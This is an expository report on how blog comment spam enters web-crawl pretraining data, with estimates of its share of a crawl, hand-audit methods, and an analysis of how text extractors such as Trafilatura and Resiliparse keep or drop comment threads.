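# What Spam in Old Web Comment Sections Teaches Language Models

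## What comment spam is and how it gets into training text

Comment spam is text posted under a web page mainly to promote a site or product or to place a link, whether or not it relates to the page. It became common on blogs around 2003, and much of it is still online under posts whose authors stopped checking years ago. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to write from text that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) have copied from the web. That text includes comment sections, so some comment spam ends up in it. The spam might teach models small bad habits, such as empty flattery, sudden turns from the subject to a product, or links nobody asked for, but it might also be too rare or too thoroughly filtered to matter.

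### Links as votes

Search engines rank pages partly by the links that point to them. Under PageRank, the algorithm on which Google built its search engine, a link counts roughly as a vote for the page it leads to, and votes from pages with many votes of their own count more. A comment form lets a stranger add a link, and therefore a vote, from somebody else's page. Shin, Gupta and Myers (2011), in *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator*, write that spammers gain both visitors who click and a higher place in search results. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel (2005), in *Blocking Blog Spam with Language Model Disagreement*, thought the gain from clicks negligible, because comment spammers placed links for crawlers and didn't expect anyone to click. That would explain why so much of the text is nonsense, since it didn't need to persuade readers.

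A single link on an obscure blog was worth very little, so spammers needed a lot of them. The Register (2007) reported that XRumer, a program that posts to blogs and forums automatically, sold for around $450. Its creator claimed that it could leave over 1,100 comments in less than 15 minutes, a rate of more than 100,000 a day. Zhang and Gu (2013), in *NEIGHBORWATCHER*, collected 38,913 sites that spammers had used and looked up the PageRank scores of a sample. Fewer than a fifth scored above 3, which is roughly the average for the web. Well-ranked sites tend to have stricter filters and posting rules, so spammers compensated by posting to many lower-ranked sites.

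In January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* introduced `rel="nofollow"`, an attribute that blog software could add automatically to every link a visitor posted. The link still worked for readers, but Google stopped counting it in search rankings to try to remove the reward for comment spam. Yahoo, MSN Search, and the makers of WordPress, Blogger, LiveJournal and other blog software also supported the attribute.

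Spam continued despite nofollow. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic about the idea but reported fellow blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would keep posting in the hope of reaching an unprotected site. Pilgrim was closer to the truth, because once a spammer owns the software, posting another comment takes almost no effort, while checking which sites use the attribute takes work. Plenty of sites did not use it at first. Mishne and colleagues noted that many bloggers disliked it and that even Yahoo's own search blog had not adopted it. Fourteen years later, Google turned off comments on its own blog, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019). Google's current guidance, *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform*, still lists leaving a link as a frequent motive and recommends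 approving suspicious contributions by hand.

The nofollow attribute changes how a search engine treats a link but removes nothing from the page. A crawler collecting training text can still copy the comment's praise, keywords and web address.

### Why abandoned blogs collect it

A stale thread is a comment section that is still open or online but that nobody moderates anymore. Stale threads suit spammers because a comment that nobody deletes keeps its link for as long as the page exists. In *Preventing Comment, Trackback and Referral Spam in dasBlog*, Hanselman (2007) compared a blog to a garden that weeds overrun during even a short absence.

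For *A Quantitative Study of Forum Spamming Using Context-based Analysis* (2007), Niu, Wang and colleagues set up three unmoderated blogs to study the comments they attracted. They posted at irregular intervals from September 2005 and stopped between early December and mid-January. The blogs received 41,100 comments, of which two were legitimate. One blog, a diary with no useful content, received 33,954 comments in its first 339 days. Half of those came in the last 30 days, about eight months after its final post. Niu and colleagues concluded that spammers target abandoned pages, but acknowledged that spam might have been increasing everywhere. They had also stopped posting on all three blogs, so there was no active one for comparison. The experiment shows that unattended blogs fill with spam, but it is weaker evidence that spammers prefer them.

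Zhang and Gu found a similar pattern over a longer period. They checked 100 blogs, 100 forums and 100 guestbooks by hand. On more than 80% of the blogs and forums, the first spam they could find was over a year older than the latest. Most of these sites had begun with genuine comments and filled with spam later. A crawler that copies a page like that gets a real article, perhaps some real discussion, and then a lot of advertising.

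Google (2017) advised site owners to disable comments on old threads. But an abandoned site has no one to do this, and disabling comments does not delete those already posted. Mishne and colleagues raised the same objection to defences such as registration in 2005, when millions of pages already carried comments.

### What a spam comment looks like

Two invented comments will serve as examples throughout. Imagine both under an old blog post about baking bread.

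> Example A: Great post! I learned so much from it and I will share it with my friends. You are a very talented writer. I also have a site about garden furniture, please come and visit: patio-chairs.example

> Example B: cheap watches buy watches online discount watch sale luxury watches best price cheap-watches.example watch-outlet.example watches free shipping

Example A starts with empty praise, which is flattery with no specific detail about the thing praised. The same sentences would fit under a post about tax law. The comment then makes a topic shift, a move from the subject at hand to an unrelated and usually promotional one, in this case from bread to garden furniture. It ends with link insertion, which means adding an unrequested web address or invitation to visit a site. Example B contains only search terms and web addresses, with no sentences, and would be much easier for a machine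 to recognize.

Mishne and colleagues collected comments from 50 blog posts. One spam comment was a string of sports-betting terms with a random number in front, which kept copies from being identical. Other spammers were cleverer. One put a joke by Douglas Adams above a link to a pharmacy, and another posed as a shopper whom Google had sent to the wrong page.

### Templates and their variants

Filters can easily block identical comments, so spammers vary the wording. They write a template with interchangeable alternatives for some words, and the software picks one from each set for every post. XRumer has a command for this, and Shin and colleagues describe the resulting comments as the same in meaning but different in form.

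Sometimes the software malfunctions and posts the template itself. The 2005 collection contains a small template with three slots. The first can be "Cool", "Nice" or "Rulezz", the second can be "blog", "portal" or "site", and the third can be any of three names for the spammer's own blog, so one line can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 comments. In April 2013, a spammer accidentally posted an entire library of templates on a programmer's blog, as Hanselman recounted in *Exposed* (2013). Language Log's *Anatomy of a spambot* (2013) reprinted several passages with the alternatives laid out, so readers can count them.

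One passage greets the blogger, explains that someone in a social media group shared the site, promises to bookmark it, and compliments its design. It has six greetings, two social networks, two words for the site, four ways to say "take a look", two verbs of enjoyment, two spellings of "bookmarking", eight adjectives for the blog, nine for its style, and three ways to say "style and design". The number of distinct comments is

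6 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 9 × 3 = 82,944.

All of them make the same remark in slightly different words, so a program that removes only exact copies would keep every one, and a model trained on them would be exposed to the same flattery repeatedly. The synonyms also produce odd wording. Another passage in the library offers "fastidious" as an alternative to "nice", so some bloggers received comments calling their article fastidious.

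Repetition made comment spam easier to filter. In *The Commentaspamapocalypse Is Nigh!*, Ingebrigtsen (2024) reports receiving about 50 spam comments a day across a few blogs. The filtering service Akismet let one through roughly every two months, or about one in 3,000. Ingebrigtsen attributed this to spammers sending the same generic messages to millions of blogs without ever referring to the post above them. Akismet says it has blocked about 574 billion pieces of spam, including contact forms and other submissions as well as comments. Inactive threads on sites without such a service had no comparable protection.

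### Spam written by language models

Spammers who use language models no longer need to repeat themselves. The blogger aphyr, who has moderated online content since about 2004, described in 2025 a new class of comments that made specific, plausible remarks about a post or photograph and then mentioned a product. One commenter admired a sidewalk lined with flowers, then brought up an online game about slopes. Another praised a story about a Haskell programming interview in some detail, then switched abruptly to a clumsy advertisement for a cryptocurrency blog. Before 2023, by aphyr's account, a spammer would have paid a person a few cents to write a comment like these. The burden now falls on moderators, who need longer to check each message.

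disassociated's *Comment spammers use AI in another assault on bloggers* (2025) describes the change on a single site. Spam there had been barely coherent, sometimes just random letters. Then, after a post about Tim Berners-Lee's proposals for AI, came comments that argued with the proposals. A link stuck to the end of the last sentence without a space gave them away, as did several reworded versions from the same IP address. Eden (2026), in *Sneaky spam in conversational replies to blog posts*, caught a more elaborate attempt: three comments, exactly three minutes apart, that appeared to be a conversation about the post. The first and third were harmless. The middle one held a casino link, without the usual "https://" that would have made it stand out.

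These accounts are anecdotes, and the bloggers infer from style that a model wrote the text. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* (2025) offers firmer evidence from the code and logs of a spam program that used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each site. The program reached at least 80,000 sites, though mostly through contact forms and chat widgets. The bloggers' accounts are also biased because they come from people who still read their comments, and spam on a stale thread would go unnoticed and unreported.

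Spammers were posting on-topic comments before language models existed. In June 2008 Willison quoted a description of a spammer who copied the top-rated Reddit comment about an article and posted it under the article itself, where it would look relevant. Language models made this kind of spam easier to produce and undermined a detection method that had looked promising. Mishne and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in a post and in its comments, treated comments with a very different vocabulary as suspect, and classified between 80% and 83% of 1,024 comments correctly. They saw that a spammer could defeat this method by imitating the post. In 2005 that required building a more complicated bot, but a language model can now do it from a one-line instruction.

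Models may also learn to slip from a subject to a product more effectively from the new comments than from example A. The shift from bread to garden furniture in example A is obvious, but the comment about the flowers moves to its product in fluent prose, which is the form we would least want a model to learn. This is conjecture, but it means that results from older spam may not carry over to newer crawls.

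### From comment box to training text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of raw text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's task is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that might follow, and training adjusts the model to make the token that really did follow more probable. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the quantity that training reduces is

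L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

with the sum running over all T tokens. Nothing in the formula separates an article from the comments below it. If example A follows the bread recipe, training makes "Great post!" a likelier continuation of a recipe, by the same procedure that teaches the model how long to knead the dough. How much likelier depends on how often such text occurs and what else follows recipes elsewhere.

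Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using material such as example conversations. A habit in the base model may or may not survive post-training, so the base model and the assistant need separate tests.

Much of the raw training text comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, and the organization deliberately curates little so that researchers can decide what to remove. Model builders usually start from filtered versions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3,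 a public training collection, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

Graf and colleagues studied text that an attacker plants, but ordinary spam gets into training text by the same route. They treat the route as a chain of conditions and multiply the probabilities that a page accepts the comment, that the comment then appears in the extracted text, and that the page then passes the filters. For spam already online, the first factor becomes the share of crawled pages that carry it. The survival rate of a stage is the share that remains after it. The full path has five steps.

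1. A spammer's software posts the comment, and the site displays it. This takes an open form and either no moderator or an inattentive one. Some sites publish all later comments from anyone whose first comment the owner has approved, so one lapse can be enough.

2. A crawler fetches the page and stores its HTML, the code from which a browser builds what a reader sees. Graf and colleagues found that comments generally sit in the static HTML, the part that arrives before any scripts run. The main content of automatically placed advertisements did not reach the scraped text at all. A free spam comment can thus get into training data where a paid advertisement cannot.

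3. An extractor, software that turns a page's HTML into plain text, decides which parts to keep. The nofollow attribute disappears here along with the rest of the code, while the words of the comment may stay.

4. Filters and deduplication reduce the collection. A document-level filter keeps or drops a whole page, so a good article can carry its spam through, or heavy spam can sink a good article. A line-level filter can drop single lines and keep the rest.

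5. Developers mix the surviving pages with text from other sources, cut everything into tokens and pretrain the model, which then learns to predict the comment along with the article above it.

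## Estimating how much of a web crawl is comment spam

No published study appears to have measured what share of a web crawl is comment spam, and the closest ones measured related quantities. Graf and colleagues counted pages with comments, regardless of what the comments said. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, counted tokens by the type of page they came from. Mishne and colleagues counted spam among the comments on 50 blog posts.

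| Source | Material | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl | Pages | 3.4% have comments |
| Wettig and colleagues | 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text | Tokens, by the main format of the page | 22.9% personal blogs, 8.3% comment sections and forums, 2.2% spam or ads |
| Mishne and colleagues | 1,024 blog comments from 2005 | Comments | 68% spam |

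None of these percentages is the one we want, and combining them takes assumptions that nobody has tested.

### How many pages have comments

Graf and colleagues drew their pages from 200 of the archive files in which Common Crawl stores its copies. They searched the HTML and classed a page as comment-bearing if they found traces of a comment system or comments. The 3.4% figure doesn't measure how long the comments are or how many are spam.

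An appendix lists the software used on pages with comments. WordPress appears on 85.2% of them, Facebook's comment tool on 19.0%, and Google's Blogger on 4.4%, with some pages using more than one. About 23% of the pages have a form that accepts comments without an account. This figure is more useful for estimating future spam than old spam, because a page whose owner closed the form in 2015 may still contain ten years of advertisements.

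The totals in the appendix do not fit the main result of 3.4%. The appendix lists 372,883 comment-bearing pages from 100 archive files, twice as many pages as Graf and colleagues scanned in total, according to the main text. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files, so 100 files should hold about 2.16 million pages, of which 17% would be comment-bearing. Perhaps the appendix includes every page with comment software installed, while the 3.4% covers only pages where somebody had commented. The 3.4% may instead be closer to a count of open forms, since the 84,429 pages with open forms would make up 3.9% of 2.16 million. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the appendix's proportions are safer to use than its totals.

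A crawl also misses the comments on some pages. Cafiero, Guille-Escuret and Ward (2021), in *No comments*, separated the comment sections from 254 French-language websites critical of vaccines. They found that crawlers generally fail to collect comments that a page loads from Facebook, and can miss those that a reader must click to unfold. A search for comment software would count such a page even though its comments are missing.

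### Why page labels hide comment spam

Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and removed noisy and duplicate pages, leaving about 200 billion tokens. They used a large language model to sort a sample of pages into 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial and personal blog, then trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the whole corpus.

Neither of the two formats that sound relevant to comment spam measures it. "Spam / Ads" is for pages that are mostly spam, stuffed keywords or short advertisements, or that have no apparent purpose. "Comment Section" covers threads under articles and entire discussion forums such as Reddit. Wettig and colleagues merged threads and forums into one format because language models struggled to tell them apart from the text alone.

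Each page gets only one label, for its most prominent format. Suppose our bread recipe is 900 words long and has 600 words of comments beneath it, half of them spam. The page is labeled a tutorial, the format that includes recipes, so all 1,500 words count as tutorial text even though 300 of them are spam. If the thread grew to 3,000 words, the label might change to comment section, but the spam still wouldn't be counted separately. The page would be labeled "Spam / Ads" only if spam dominated it, and that category also includes many pages that never had a comment form.

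The 2.2% in the "Spam / Ads" category is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on comment spam. Personal blogs alone hold 22.9% of the tokens. If 1% of the text on those pages were comment spam, it would make up 0.23% of the corpus, about a tenth the size of the "Spam / Ads" category, but that category would include none of it.

Labelling errors also matter, especially for a small category. The large model was at least 75% confident about the format of 79% of the test pages. On those pages, the small model agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. If the small model wrongly put 1% of ordinary text into "Spam / Ads", the mistakes would make up nearly half of the category. The pages were also labelled after filtering, so the shares describe the text that remained, not the original crawl.

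Later datasets have more detailed labels. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) applies the same formats to 23.6 billion pages and allows an optional second label, so a blog post with a long thread can be labeled as both a personal blog and a comment section. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) allow several content types per page and rate commercial bias on a five-level scale. They have released such annotations for over three billion documents. These labels could help locate pages worth checking, but they describe whole pages, so a moderate rating for commercial bias could come from a sales pitch in the article or from thirty advertisements in the comments below it.

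### How much of a thread is spam

Mishne and colleagues supplied the only hand-labelled figure of the three, as part of a test of automatic spam detection. That test flagged comments whose vocabulary differed sharply from the post's. To measure the difference, Mishne and colleagues scored each comment C against its post P with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

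D = Σ p_C(w) log [p_C(w) / p_P(w)],

where the sum runs over all words w, and p_C(w) and p_P(w) are the word's probabilities in the comment and the post. A word that is equally common in both adds nothing. A word that is common in the comment and absent from the post adds a lot. To avoid dividing by zero, they mixed the frequencies in each text with those of the web in general, at a ratio of nine to one.

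In example B, the list of watch advertisements, 4 of the 17 words are "watches", which never appears in the bread recipe. If the word makes up one in 100,000 words on the web, its probability is about 0.21 for the comment and 0.000001 for the post. That word alone adds about 2.6 to the score, using natural logarithms. Example A would score lower because "great", "learned" and "friends" might appear under any post.

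The method then treated all the scores on a page as a mix of two overlapping bell curves, one for genuine comments and one for spam, and set a cutoff between them. The full design also compared each comment with the page it linked to. A spammer could pass the first check by borrowing words from the recipe, but the comment would then look nothing like the linked furniture shop's page. Mishne and colleagues ran out of time to test this second check, so their published accuracy comes only from comparing posts with comments.

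The 68% does not depend on any of this, because Mishne and colleagues read the comments themselves, judging 692 of the 1,024 to be link spam and the other 332 legitimate. But their sample was not meant to represent the web. All 50 pages had both spam and genuine comments, which excludes threads with only one or the other. The researchers also removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which probably lowered the spam share, since spammers repeat themselves more than readers do.

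The estimate is also less precise than the sample size suggests. If the 1,024 comments were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. But comments under the same post aren't independent, because they share a moderator and attract the same spammers. If we assume this gives them a correlation of 0.3, the sample is worth about 150 independent comments and the margin grows to 7 or 8 points. The sample also dates from 2005, when nofollow was a few months old and language models were not writing the spam. Since then, filters have improved, which would lower the share of spam, and many more blogs have been abandoned, which would raise it. We don't know which change has had the larger effect.

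*Bayesian Based Comment Spam Defending Tool* (2010) cites a higher figure from Akismet, which said in 2008 that 88% of all comments were spam. That figure counts comments arriving at a filter, but a crawler sees only those that got past it. At 88%, there are about 7.3 spam comments for every genuine one. If a filter lets through one spam comment in 3,000, as Ingebrigtsen estimated for Akismet in 2024, and keeps every genuine comment, spam falls to about 0.24% of the comments on the page. Without a filter or a moderator, it stays at 88%. On the unattended blogs that Niu and colleagues set up, it was almost 100%.

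The share of spam on a page depends mostly on whether anyone was maintaining it. Estimating an average for the crawl requires knowing how many pages with comments have abandoned threads, and there seems to be no count of those.

### A rough estimate

We can still work out what order of magnitude to expect. The share of crawled text that is comment spam is roughly

S = a × r × c × s,

where a is the share of pages with comments, r is the length of those pages relative to the average page, c is the share of their words in comments, and s is the share of those comment words that are spam.

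| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a, pages with comments | 3.4% | Measured by Graf and colleagues in one crawl |
| r, relative length | 1 | Assumed |
| c, share of words in comments | 20% | Assumed |
| s, share of comment words that are spam | 30% or 68% | 30% is assumed; 68% borrows the 2005 figure from Mishne and colleagues |

With 30% spam, the result is 0.034 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.00204, or about 0.2% of tokens. With 68%, it is about 0.5%. A trillion tokens of such text would include between about 2 and 5 billion tokens of comment spam. This estimate is for the text of crawled pages before any filtering, so the share that reaches a model could be quite different.

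Only the first factor comes from a measurement of a recent crawl, and the mismatch in the appendix leaves some doubt about it. The assumed 20% could be far too low for some sites. *Who is Addressed in this Comment?* (2018) reports that the German news site Spiegel Online averages 457 words per article, 66 comments per discussion and 69 words per comment. If a page showed the full discussion, comments would make up about 4,550 of its 5,000 words, or 91%. Many blog posts, by contrast, have a single comment.

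Using 68% for the last factor also assumes that spam comments are as long as genuine ones, since Mishne and colleagues counted comments, not words. If spam comments were half as long on average, they would make up 68% of the comments but only 52% of the words.

The estimate may be too low, judging by the format labels. If 3.4% of pages have comments, and comments make up 20% of the words on those pages, then comments would be 0.68% of all crawled text. Wettig and colleagues classified 8.3% of their tokens as belonging to comment sections and forums. Forums may account for most of the difference, and earlier cleaning of the corpus could have raised the share. But if even a quarter of that 8.3% came from pages with threads under articles, those pages alone would make up 2.1% of the corpus, three times the estimate for all comments.

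The estimate varies widely with the assumptions. It is below 0.01% if 5% of words are in comments and 5% of those are spam, and rises to 1.5% if those shares are 50% and 90%. This range isn't a confidence interval, because we don't know how likely either extreme is. Still, it seems unlikely that comment spam fills a tenth of a general crawl, unless Graf and colleagues missed most of the pages with comments or those pages are very long.

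Comment spam is also unevenly distributed, which an average doesn't show. On one site studied by Cafiero and colleagues, which campaigned against aluminium in vaccines, spam comments so dominated the vocabulary that the site resembled an online textile shop. A crawl with 0.2% comment spam would contain many pages without any spam and a few that are almost entirely spam.

### Auditing a crawl by hand

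Someone with access to a crawl could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. The procedure proposed below combines methods that researchers have used for related problems.

1. **Sample pages from the original HTML.** Choose archive files at random, then pages at random within each. If 3.4% of pages have comments, a sample of 30,000 will yield about 1,000 of them. Software can find these, but a person should also check several hundred of the pages it rejects. If it misses comments on just 1% of the rejected pages, the true share of pages with comments is about 4.4%, not 3.4%.

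2. **Split each thread into comments.** Cafiero and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Rough slicing cuts out the whole section between an opening and a closing pattern in the HTML, which is enough to measure how many words are in comments. Precise slicing separates each comment and records its text, date, author and any website the author gave. No standard layout exists, so someone must inspect the code and write patterns for each kind of site. Cafiero and colleagues recommend looking for missing or repeated boundaries. If every section from a site comes out the same size, either the slicing has failed or nobody has commented.

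3. **Write down what counts as spam before labelling anything.** The general definition of comment spam turns on the commenter's main purpose, which a labeller has to guess, so hard cases need a rule and an example each. Many of the comments that defeated the 2005 method were three or four words long, such as "That sounds cool", and most had no outside link. A reader could easily have written that. The same words from an author named "Cheap Watches", whose name links to a shop, are spam. Labellers should therefore see the author's name and website as well as the text, and should have a "cannot tell" option. They should also record empty praise, topic shifts and inserted links separately, because a model might learn one of these habits without the others.

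4. **Have two people label the same comments independently.** If they disagree often, the criteria need rewriting. Otherwise the final percentage will depend on who did the work.

5. **Weight the results by tokens.** Add up the tokens in spam comments and divide by all tokens on all sampled pages, including the pages without comments. Averaging the spam share of each page gives a different answer. Imagine one page with 100 words of genuine comments and another with 900 words of spam. The average page has a spam share of 50%, but 90% of the comment text is spam.

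6. **Report an interval.** A computer can estimate one by drawing whole sites at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result several thousand times. The middle 95% of those results gives the interval. Drawing individual comments instead would make it too narrow, for the same reason that the 2005 sample is worth less than its size suggests.

Measuring agreement in step 4 takes some care, because two people can agree often just by calling almost everything genuine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

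κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often the labellers agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two people label 1,000 comments and disagree on 50. If each calls half of the comments spam, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.90. If each calls only 5% spam, P_e rises to 0.905 and kappa drops to 0.47, although they still agree on 95% of the comments.

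Essential AI saw similar swings in its page labels. For one category, kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.27 when raw agreement fell from 0.93 to 0.79. These low values reflect real disagreement about what counts as spam. In the example with 5% spam, both labellers mark the same 25 comments as spam, while at least one of them marks 75. The share of spam could be as low as 2.5% or as high as 7.5%, depending on how they resolve their disagreements. An audit should report raw agreement, kappa and these counts together.

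Labelling comments is likely to be harder than it sounds. When Essential AI had people label web pages, agreement between pairs of them (kappa, averaged over four categories) ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Deciding whether a comment is spam is simpler than applying some of those categories, but comments written by language models will make it harder.

The amount of labelling is manageable. Two people who each spent ten seconds per comment could label ten comments from each of 1,000 pages in about 56 hours of combined work. For long threads, they can read a random selection of comments and scale up by the number of words in the thread. A few pages with very long threads, like those on Niu and colleagues' abandoned blogs, could contain more spam than the rest of the sample. The auditor can therefore include more pages with long threads, then reduce their weight in the estimate to match how common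 they are.

A language model could extend the labelling to a much larger sample. In Essential AI's comparison, every person agreed more closely with two language models than with the other people. The two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, but they could make the same mistakes. The hand-labelled comments are still needed to estimate how much spam the model misses and how many genuine comments it flags.

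An easier way to start is with the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues released with format labels and token counts. Anyone can check how much comment spam is in pages labeled "Personal Blog" or "Tutorial". Their WebOrganizer classifier also gives a probability for every format, so an auditor could pick out blog posts for which "Comment Section" was a close second, since those probably have long threads. This would measure spam only in cleaned text, and without the HTML it would be harder to see where one comment ends and the next begins.

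### Searching for known templates

A search can cover an entire corpus, while a hand audit covers only a sample, but the searcher has to know what text to look for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of FineWeb for output from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. The search found one page, whose timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. That was about the number to expect, because the relevant crawl held 34 such pages and a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had kept 3.0% of the nonsense pages it processed.

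The leaked template library from 2013 provides search terms for comment spam. A pattern that accepts any of the listed alternatives in each slot would find every version of a template, while a search for one exact comment would miss nearly all of them. Some results would be false alarms, including Language Log's article about the library, so someone should read a sample of the matches.

Even a well-designed pattern will miss most comment spam. It finds only the templates that somebody has leaked or reconstructed, and spammers can change the wording whenever they like. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) tracked the vocabulary of several kinds of Chinese web content over five years. Some terms, such as the word for "casino", lasted, but few did in the faster-changing categories, and according to the study, fixed keyword lists quickly go out of date.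 Comments that a language model writes afresh for each post have no template to search for.

A hand audit could show how large the undercount is. Suppose the labellers find 300 spam comments and the patterns match 12 of them, or 4%. Each match in the full corpus would then represent about 25 spam comments. With only 12 matches, the true multiplier could be from about 15 to 43. Template counts are more dependable for comparing the same crawl before and after a filter. The multiplier matters less there if the filter removes template spam and other comment spam at similar rates.

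## How text extraction and deduplication treat comment threads

Comment spam reaches a model only if it remains after a page's HTML is converted into plain text. Developers then deduplicate the text by removing repeated pages or passages. The usual method compares whole pages, so it misses most comment spam, even though spammers repeat themselves.

### Three routes from HTML to text

Common Crawl publishes each crawl in two main forms. WARC files hold the original HTML, and WET files hold the plain text Common Crawl extracted from it. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists how the main public datasets obtained their text. C4, a 2019 dataset still common in training data, used the WET files. FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the dataset behind the Falcon models, used an extractor called Trafilatura. DCLM used another extractor, Resiliparse, and, according to Graf and colleagues,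 so did Dolma 3.

WET files contain a lot of boilerplate, the menus, footers and other text around a page's content. Developers of newer datasets run their own extractors partly to remove it. Reader comments in a page's HTML probably stay in the WET text too, though no one seems to have measured how often.

Trafilatura's *Python usage* lists a separate setting for comments that is on by default, but a dataset's developers can override it. Hugging Face built FineWeb using Trafilatura with `favour_precision=True`, which removes more clutter but can lose some text. That setting is independent of the one for comments, so FineWeb could have been built with comments on or off. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* directs readers to the exact scripts in datatrove, the company's public code library, where they can check the comment setting.

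Resiliparse extracts all visible text by default. DCLM's developers turned on its `main_content` option, which removes navigation, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* doesn't list comments among the elements removed. Another option treats comment sections as main content, but Resiliparse's documentation gives its default only as "None", and other defaults on the same page contradict the manual. Graf and colleagues provide better evidence that comments can survive extraction. They replaced real comments with their own text, and 71.9% of it remained after Resiliparse ran.

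| Route | Datasets | Are comments kept by default? | What is known about the datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WET files | C4, the first Dolma | Probably | No separate extraction step |
| Trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb | Yes | FineWeb favored precision; comment settings unconfirmed for both |
| Resiliparse | DCLM, Dolma 3 | Yes, when extracting all visible text; unclear for main content only | DCLM used main content only; most comments survived in a test of Dolma 3's pipeline |

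The missing setting could make a large difference to how many comments FineWeb contains. With comments off, the dataset would contain mostly those that Trafilatura failed to recognize, while with comments on, it could contain most of those in the HTML. To find out which setting was used, researchers could take a few hundred FineWeb pages that have comments, find their original HTML in Common Crawl, and run Trafilatura on each page with comments on and then off, using the version that was current when Hugging Face built the dataset. They could then check which output matches the text in FineWeb.

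### How software recognizes a comment section

An extractor can use a page's HTML to find comments without interpreting their text. HTML divides a page into containers, which web designers usually name. A blog might put its comments in a list named `commentlist`, for example, and an extractor can search for that name.

The rules are easy to read in Docs.rs' *trafilatura 0.2.0*, a third-party Rust version of Trafilatura. They match sections, lists and general-purpose containers with names such as "comment-list", "post-comments" or "disqus_thread". The broadest rule matches any section or general-purpose container whose HTML class contains "comment".

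These rules would miss a thread in a container named "responses" or the German "kommentare", or an old guestbook laid out as a table. The broadest rule would also match a container named "commentary", which might hold an opinion column. Even a correct match can be useless, as with "disqus_thread". The Disqus service loads comments with a script, so that container is usually empty in Common Crawl's copy.

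If Trafilatura fails to recognize a comment section, it may extract comments inside the article's container as part of the article. It usually drops comments outside that container.

When it does find the section and comments are on, the Trafilatura source code processes the page in this order:

1. It copies the text of the comments and removes their section from the page.
2. It extracts the article from what remains.
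3. It adds the comments after the article, with only a line break in between.

Example A, the garden-furniture comment, would therefore follow the last instruction of our bread recipe as if it were the next paragraph.

FineWeb may still contain comments, even though the documentation describes the precision setting as pruning them "more aggressively". In the current code, the pruning runs after Trafilatura has copied the comments in step 1, so it removes leftover comments from the article but doesn't affect that copy. The pruning removes recognized comment sections completely only when comment extraction is off.

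Trafilatura discards a page for being too short only if both the article and the comments are too short, so a one-line post on an abandoned blog can pass because of the spam below it. When the extracted article is very short, Trafilatura also tries other extraction methods on copies of the page that still contain the comments. Some spam could then be extracted as article text even with comment extraction turned off. The precision setting makes this less likely by skipping the last of these attempts.

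### Which spam extraction removes

Some extractors classify passages by their wording instead of the names of their HTML containers. jusText, which was used to build the Nemotron-CC dataset, splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of links, and its share of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "with"). Stop words are much more frequent in full sentences than in menus.

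Example B, the list of watch advertisements, contains no stop words. In example A, they make up 19 of the 35 words, or 54%. NVIDIA's data-preparation software sets a minimum stop-word density of 32% for text from Resiliparse, so example A would pass and example B would fail. Similarly, Trafilatura's older code deletes paragraphs, lists and containers from the article if they consist mostly of links.

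The spam that survives these rules is probably more fluent on average than the spam on the original pages. The rules were designed to remove clutter, so they are more likely to remove nonsense full of keywords than a friendly comment with one link, which resembles ordinary writing. This is an inference from the rules, since no study seems to have compared comment spam before and after extraction. If this is right, models are trained on relatively little of the spam that looks worst to a human reader and more of the kind that might teach empty praise and topic shifts.

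Extraction can also remove a spam comment's link but keep its praise. Trafilatura's *Core functions* shows that the tool discards the addresses behind links by default and keeps only the visible words. The address in example A is visible, so it would stay. But many spammers write only "Great post!" and link their names to a shop. A model trained on the extracted text of such a comment could learn empty praise from it but not link insertion.

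### What happens when developers combine extractors

Li and colleagues ran Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText on the same crawled pages, then applied DCLM's filters and deduplication to each extractor's output. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. Since the later steps were the same, the choice of extractor changed which pages passed.

The choice of text extractor made little difference to test scores. Across three training runs with small models, the average score on a set of language benchmarks was 28.3 with text from Resiliparse and 28.6 with text from Trafilatura. Scores varied from run to run by more than this 0.3-point difference.

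In the largest test, Resiliparse alone yielded 386 billion tokens. Adding one version of each page that only Trafilatura or jusText had saved increased the total by 46%, to 565 billion. The gain rose to 71% when Li and colleagues also loosened the quality threshold for those two tools, then fell to 58% after another round of deduplication. Benchmark scores stayed about the same, so developers short of text have good reason to adopt the method.

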